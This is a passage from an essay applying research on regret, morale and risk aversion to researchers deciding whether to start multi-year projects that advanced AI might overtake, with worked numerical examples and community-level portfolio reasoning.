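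People also tend to expect more regret than they end up feeling, at least after small disappointments. In *Looking Forward to Looking Backward* (2004), Daniel Gilbert, Carey Morewedge and colleagues compared predicted and actual regret among students who lost a contest and passengers who missed a subway train. People overestimated how much worse a near miss would feel than a clear miss. Gilbert and colleagues think people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise.

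Ord imagines being disappointed when the manuscript is finished and the publisher is already at work, which is a near miss of this kind. But the years spent on a book can't be recovered, whereas someone who misses a train waits only a few minutes for the next one. Someone who has lost five years' work may find it much harder to avoid self-blame.

None of these psychologists studied researchers whose work AI might overtake. Their participants were mostly students, commuters, online volunteers and museum visitors, and they were often judging somebody else's decision or a bet worth a few hundred dollars. Outcome bias is large and has replicated well, so it probably affects how researchers judge one another too. These experiments don't show how strongly the fear of regret affects a person deciding whether to spend five years on a project.

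### When regret deserves some weight

If a researcher still dreads a project after doing the arithmetic, she may have left something out. The project might use up her savings, or keep her in a city where her partner can't find work. She may sense such drawbacks before she can name them. Once she names one, she can include it in the comparison at full weight, because it doesn't depend on whether AI overtakes the project.

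Regret is also unpleasant in itself, and Loomes and Sugden argued that taking this into account isn't irrational. But the researcher should count it in proportion to its size. At a 50% risk of being overtaken, the project worth 100 leads the short work by 10. Regret would cancel that lead only if it were as bad for her as losing 20 units of value, or two and a half years of short work. At a 30% risk, the project worth 60 leads by only 2, so regret equal to about 6.7 units, or ten months of short work, would be enough.

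Regret about being overtaken can reasonably settle a close decision, but it would have to be very severe to outweigh a large advantage for the long project. The researcher should also subtract any regret she would feel if she did the short work and AI progress turned out to be slow.

Morale may matter more than regret. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI safety, says in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Timelines and Human Psychology (with Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse)* that she wants some people to take on projects that would need ten years to produce results. But she thinks working on something with a 50% chance of being useless would probably be demoralising, which makes her much less sure what to advise any one person.

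*Man's Search for Meaning* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008) describes an experiment on how people's effort changes when their work seems pointless. The experimenters paid students to build Lego figures, with slightly less for each additional one, and let them stop whenever they liked. They left one group's finished figures on the desk, but took apart each of the other group's figures while the student was building the next. The pay rates were the same, but students in the first group built 10.6 figures on average and those in the second built 7.2.

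A similar fall in effort would be serious for a long project. If fear that the project would be wasted lowered the researcher's morale and made her work a third more slowly, her five-year project would take seven and a half years. At the constant risk that adds up to 50% over five years, her chance of finishing in time would fall to about 35%. The project's expected value would then be 35, less than the 40 she could get from the short work.

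The effect on her would probably be smaller. The students knew their work was pointless because they watched someone undo it, whereas she faces only a chance that hers will be pointless, and she may enjoy it or learn from it. The best guide to how she would react is how she worked on earlier projects that could easily have come to nothing. If she slowed down badly on those, she should estimate a longer schedule for this one.

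She may also be able to protect her morale. In another of Ariely and colleagues' experiments, students searched sheets of letters for pairs. They completed 9.0 sheets on average when the experimenter looked over each one, 6.8 when he put it on a pile without looking, and 6.3 when he shredded it. Ignoring the students' work reduced their output nearly as much as shredding it. A researcher with a colleague who reads each chapter as she finishes it may keep up a much better pace than one who works alone for three years.

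Hastings-Woodhouse found that trying to predict ever more precisely when AI would arrive made her anxious, and she thinks doing too much of it is counterproductive. She recommends accepting the uncertainty, spending less time on social media and keeping some hours free of the subject. A researcher who has already scheduled reviews could leave new forecasts until the next review, unless something meets one of her conditions for stopping.

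### After the project has begun

The fear of waste is a reason not to start a project. Once a researcher is two years in, the same fear can keep her going, because stopping would make the waste certain. This is how sunk costs influence people who know they should ignore them.

The experiment with Mr Paul and Mr George suggests another reason for the reversal. People expect to feel worse about a bad outcome if it came from making a change than if it came from leaving things as they were. Starting a project is a change for a researcher who hasn't begun, but once she is working on it, the change is quitting. She may therefore be too reluctant to start and later too reluctant to stop, even if her view of the odds stays the same.

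Gilovich and Medvec also argue that people work harder to justify an unfortunate action than an unfortunate failure to act, and find more silver linings in it. This may ease the regret, but it makes the researcher a poor judge of her own project. If she decides in the third year that the friendships and skills she has gained would justify the work even if AI overtook it, she should check whether she thought so at the start. Charbel-Raphaël's worry about motivated reasoning among people who love long-term theory applies to anyone who has already spent years on a project.

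### Checks before committing

A researcher can't stop herself from expecting regret, but she can take some steps to keep it in proportion.

- **Write down the odds and the reasons before starting.** For the test for hidden abilities, the note might put the chance of being overtaken at 50% and the haircut at 40%, and explain why she thinks the test is 2.5 times as valuable as her next-best project. If she gives a dated copy to a colleague, people can later judge the decision by what she knew when she made it.
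- **Imagine both regrets in equal detail.** She could write a page about the day AI overtakes her project and another about a day in 2036 when somebody needs the work and nobody has done it. She then has to weigh each page by its probability, because a vivid description of an unlikely event is still about an unlikely event.
- **Change the probability and see whether the answer changes.** If she would turn the project down at a 5% risk as firmly as at 50%, the probability isn't affecting her decision. The same is true if she would go ahead at 95%.
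- **Ask what exactly would be bad about it.** If the answer is a cost, such as lost savings, she can add it to the comparison. If the answer is that a particular colleague would be proved right, she can ask how much of the project's value she would give up to avoid that.
- **Get an outside view at each review.** A colleague who doesn't know how long she has spent on the project can judge whether the remaining work is worth doing.
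- **Afterwards, compare the result with the note.** One project that AI overtook says little about an estimate of 50%. If AI overtakes five out of five projects that she gave even odds, she has probably been underestimating the risk, although the same breakthrough may have overtaken all of them.

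## Risk aversion and the spread of projects across a community

A researcher who has gone through all those checks may still turn down the long project because she prefers a sure 40 to an even chance of 100 or nothing, rather than because she fears feeling foolish. Most people would take a certain £400,000 over a coin toss for £1 million, and that would be reasonable. It is less clear whether she should treat the good her work does in the same way, because other people receive that good and other researchers are working towards it too.

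### A sure 40 or an even chance of 100

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximising expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, and lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to it. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, illustrates this challenge with a choice between two units of value for certain and an even chance of five units or nothing. The gamble is worth 2.5 units on average, but the post argues that a rational person may choose either option.

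The philosopher Lara Buchak has worked out a theory that allows this. In ordinary expected value, only the probabilities and the values of the outcomes matter. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds a person's attitude to risk. The calculation starts with the worst outcome, which the person is sure to do at least as well as, and then adds each possible improvement on it:

Risk-weighted expected utility = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

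Here u₁ to uₙ are the values of the outcomes from worst to best, and p₂ is the chance of getting at least u₂, and so on. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance counts for a quarter of its size.

Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job worth 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected value is 4.01, slightly better than the job, but its risk-weighted value with r(p) = p² is only 3.10. Using this function is the same as valuing a gamble by the average result of the worse of two independent tries.

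With the same function, the five-year project worth 100 counts for 25 at even odds, well below the sure 40. To be worth choosing, it would have to be four times as good as a safe alternative, instead of twice as good. But five short projects that face the same yearly risk would also lose value, to about 19, so the long project would still be better than the short ones. Residual value helps a risk-averse researcher more, because she gets it either way and it counts in full. If the project kept 40% of its value after AI overtook it, it would count for 55 and beat the safe alternative.

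Critics object that people who follow Buchak's rule can end up accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain. She argues that these objections don't show that maximizing expected utility is the only rational rule. Even if she is right, her theory doesn't settle what the researcher should be averse to.

### A bad result for the world or for her own record

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of risk aversion. A person may be especially keen to avoid bad outcomes for the world, or she may want to avoid having made no difference herself, which the paper calls "difference-making risk aversion". The paper argues that this second kind conflicts with benevolence, which it takes to mean wanting the world to be better.

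One example is a donor who thinks that each of two charities has a 50% chance of doing no good. If he splits his money between them, the chance that none of it does any good may fall to 25%. But if one charity is slightly better on average, splitting does less expected good than giving everything to that charity. *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences…* (Snowden, 2015) argues that risk aversion is unjustified when a person's preferences are altruistic, and that someone making a single donation should choose one charity.

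Another of their examples uses a coin toss, and its numbers can be applied to the treaty designer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another team will solve the problem of checking compliance. Without her help, the world will be at 10 on some scale of goodness if that team succeeds and at 0 if it fails. Writing briefings would add 10 in either case. Her own design would add nothing if the other team succeeded and 22 if it failed.

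| Choice | World if the other team succeeds | World if it fails | Her own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Briefings | 20 | 10 | 10 for certain |
| Treaty design | 10 | 22 | 0 or 22 |

With either choice, the world has a 50% chance of ending up at 10. Otherwise it ends up at 20 with the briefings and 22 with the design. Anyone who cares only about the world should therefore choose the design, however much they dislike risk. But if the designer applies the squared weights to her own contribution, the design counts for 5.5 and the briefings for 10, so she chooses the briefings.

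The result depends on why the project would become moot. Here good news would make it moot, so her design helps exactly when the world needs it. If the window for influence closes early instead, the project fails in what may already be the worse case, and aversion to bad outcomes for the world gives her a reason to prefer work that would help in that case. At even odds, the squared weights put 75% of the weight on the worse of two possible worlds. A project worth 100 only when AI comes late therefore counts for 25 if early AI is the worse world, and for 75 if late AI is. This assumes that one project is too small to change which world is worse.

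Greaves and colleagues also show how people who each play safe can do worse together. In their example, Rio and Renzo can each either save two lives for certain but cause a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. If both play safe, they save four lives and cause the harm twice. If both gamble, they are certain to save four lives and cause no harm.

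Suppose one AI researcher has a project worth 100 only if AI arrives before 2032, and another has a project worth 100 only if it arrives later. If the odds are even, each has a 50% chance of achieving nothing, but together they are certain to achieve 100. If both avoid that risk by choosing safe work worth 40 each, they achieve 80 in total.

According to Greaves and colleagues, people who choose this way may really want their own lives to have meaning. They compare such a person to a patient who hopes his illness is more severe because treatment would then give him six more years of life instead of two, even though he would die 13 years sooner. They doubt that a life gains meaning from benevolence if the person makes choices that a benevolent person wouldn't make. They don't claim that the argument about collective action is conclusive, and they leave open whether considerations other than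 benevolence matter morally.

A defender of risk aversion can reply that a researcher knows far more about what her project would add than about how the world will turn out, so choosing work that will probably help may be a sensible rule of thumb. This preference also doesn't have to come from wanting personal credit. A taxpayer with no part in the work could object to a government spending its whole AI safety budget on a plan with a 1% chance of working.

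This reply is somewhat persuasive against plans that almost certainly do nothing. It is weaker at even odds, because the researcher can estimate both outcomes and doesn't need a rule of thumb. The taxpayer's complaint is also about what a whole budget achieves, not whether each project in it is safe. Greaves and colleagues note that if the members of a group are risk-averse about the difference they make together, Rio and Renzo's problem can't arise within the group.

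### Income, credentials and deadlines

None of this applies to the researcher's own income. The first £30,000 matters far more to her than the next £30,000, so she has good reason to be cautious with it. Buchak's start-up example is a choice of this kind, since the person choosing bears the loss. A researcher may also need a publication before her contract comes up for renewal, a doctorate before her funding ends, or a job offer before her visa expires.

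She should treat such a need as a condition the plan has to meet and then choose the best plan that meets it. This often lowers expected value only a little. Suppose she needs one solid paper within a year. She could write it in six months and then start the five-year project. At the usual constant risk, the delay lowers the project's expected value from 50 to about 47. The paper would be worth 4 whenever she wrote it, so writing it first lowers the total expected value by about 3 compared with writing it after the project.

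A researcher shouldn't count the same worry twice by protecting her income and then also marking down the project's benefit to others. If her income is the only obstacle, a funder could promise her six months' pay if AI overtakes the project. At even odds, the funder's expected cost is three months' pay, which might be cheap for a project it values highly.

### Ten projects and one breakthrough

A funder with many projects can usually ignore the risk in each one. Suppose ten researchers each choose between a long project, which has a 50% chance of finishing before AI overtakes it and is worth 100 if it does, and safe work worth 40 regardless of when AI arrives. If all ten choose the long project and the risks are independent, about five will finish in time. There is a 95% chance that at least three will, and about a one in a thousand chance that none will.

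If a single event threatens all the projects instead, the expected total is still 500, but the outcome is equally likely to be 1,000 or nothing. The table also includes an intermediate case, with a 30% chance of a breakthrough that overtakes every project and separate risks that bring each project's total risk to 50%.

| Ten projects | Expected total | Standard deviation | Chance that none pays off | Value with squared weights |
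|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, independent risks | 500 | 158 | 0.1% | 412 |
| Long, partly shared risk | 500 | 348 | 30% | About 310 |
| Long, one shared risk | 500 | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| Safe | 400 | 0 | 0% | 400 |

If the risks are independent, a group of ten researchers that applies Buchak's squared weights to its total should still prefer the long projects, which are worth 412 together, against 400 for the safe ones. If each researcher applied those weights to her own project alone, she would value the long project at 25 and the safe one at 40, and would choose the safe one. A hundred independent long projects would be worth about 47 each under these weights, nearly their expected value of 50. A researcher whose project is one of many can therefore usually be close to risk neutral about it.

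Long projects in AI safety probably share much of their risk. An early breakthrough that ended the chance to have influence would make the book, the treaty design and the new institute moot at once. The correlation isn't complete, because an automated coder could replace a software tool without affecting the treaty, and a change in model design could ruin an interpretability study without affecting interviews with office workers. A funder who wanted less variation in the total value of their projects could choose ones that would become moot for different reasons.

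The shared risk doesn't lower the expected total, so it matters only if the community has a reason to prefer a steadier total, such as diminishing returns. If several teams design treaty checks and all of them finish in time, the fifth design adds less than the first. Suppose, for example, that the benefit to the world is the square root of the community's total. With independent risks, all ten researchers should still take long projects. With one shared risk of 50%, only three should, and the other seven should do the safe work.

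The number who should take long projects depends heavily on the risk of being overtaken. At 20%, Ord's figure for his book, nine of the ten should. At 60%, none should, because a long project is then worth no more than the safe work even on average. So two people may disagree about the right mix of projects only because they disagree about when AI will arrive.

### Covering early and late arrival

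Ord wants the community as a whole to cover each plausible period, while individuals specialise in the one where they can do most. Three researchers working full time on long projects may achieve more than ten who each spend three-tenths of their time on them, because a book or an institute may get nowhere on a day and a half a week. Someone well placed to achieve something now should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up just because AI might come first.

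He extends his volcano example to explain this. If the volcano might erupt within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, because there would be no time to build anything. If it might not erupt for ten years, the town should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. Different people can work on the plan and the earthworks.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society hedge more against advanced AI arriving early, when the world would be least prepared. He favours putting somewhat more effort into early scenarios than their probability would justify. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging heavily in this way, and may now be betting on an early date rather than hedging against one. He concludes that they probably underrate work that needs five or more years to pay off, such as founding a field, training students or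 doing foundational research.

He argues that some plans make sense only if AI comes late. His example is building a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if AI were two years away but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away. High unemployment might also have made voters much more supportive of regulation by 2035. A community that considered only plans that would work in today's politics would have no plans ready for that change.

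However, his evidence that the community neglects such work is thin. He sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, but people may make those pleas because too few others are doing short-timeline work. He says he isn't sure, because the full range of work is hard to know.

The case for early scenarios has also grown stronger since Ord wrote. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI better than top experts has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, a five-year project that such AI would make moot may well have more than a 60% chance of being overtaken. The ten researchers should then all do work that pays off sooner. If early work also has the greater leverage that Greenblatt claims, even a community that leaned heavily towards the next two years might have its balance about right. Ord's advice is better supported for projects that only transformative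 AI, as he defines it, would make moot, and for researchers who won't get another chance at a senior post or a new institute.

### Work that helps whenever AI arrives

A community can avoid part of this argument by choosing work that is useful on any timeline. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, listed four policies of this kind in *Import AI 405*. He had been calling for independent organisations to test AI systems, governments to monitor AI's effects on the economy, more investment in chip manufacturing and electricity, and better security at the leading AI companies. He called them "no regret" actions because they would help whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040.

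But Clark raised these measures to ask whether they were enough. He was increasingly worried that powerful systems might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and thought the measures would almost certainly fall short if they did. More drastic steps might then be necessary, which people would regret if powerful AI came late. A company could adopt security so strict that it made its staff miserable and slowed their research. Governments could require outside testing before any release, at the risk of a backlash. Campaigners could stage alarming demonstrations of how people might misuse AI, but if the danger didn't appear, policymakers might ignore the next warning. Ord has a similar concern about statements that would discredit people working on AI risk if timelines turned out to be long.

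Clark calls an action "no regret" if it does some good in every case. Savage defines regret as the shortfall from the best available option, and by that definition the same action could leave a lot of regret. Suppose a no-regret policy is worth 40 whenever AI arrives, while a drastic one is worth 120 if AI comes early and -20 if it comes late. At even odds, the drastic policy has an expected value of 50, so it is the better choice. If the chance of an early arrival is below about 43%, the no-regret policy is better.

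Two people can sometimes do better by specialising than by both following no-regret policies. If one follows the drastic policy and the other works on a long project worth 100 only if AI comes late, together they achieve 120 in the early case and 80 in the late one. Two people on no-regret policies achieve 80 in both. The specialists do at least as well in either case, provided both do their part. For a researcher who can't tell what others are doing, work that helps on any timeline has the advantage that its value doesn't depend on them.

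### Choosing without knowing what others are doing

In the example with a shared 50% risk and a square-root benefit, a researcher should take a long project if no more than two of the other nine have one. In practice she won't know the number. If she thinks it equally likely that none of the others has a long project and that five do, the gain from choosing a long project in the first case nearly cancels the loss in the second. Her guess then gives her almost no reason to prefer either kind of project.

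How well a project suits a researcher usually matters more than the balance of projects across the community. If her long project were worth 150 instead of 100, she should take it even if five of the others already had long projects. A researcher can therefore choose based on balance when her options are about equal, but mostly ignore it when she has an unusually good opportunity.

She can also check how projects in her area are spread, because funders publish many of their grants. She could sort last year's awards by when each project would be useful and what would make it moot. The topic is a poor guide to either, since "AI governance" covers both a briefing for next month's vote and a treaty design for 2032. She could also ask two or three grant-makers what they turn down, which published lists leave out. This count would miss work inside companies and governments, but it would be better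 evidence of the spread than the number of essays urging people to hurry.

She should allow for other people reading the same advice. If ten researchers hear that long projects are neglected and all switch, the community ends up with ten long projects when it needed three. Telling colleagues and funders her plans before she commits makes this less likely. Ord addresses his advice about the overall mix to individuals, but also to funders, career advisers and people who build the movement. These groups are better placed to act on it because, for example, a funder with ten applications can pick three long projects, while each applicant sees only her own.
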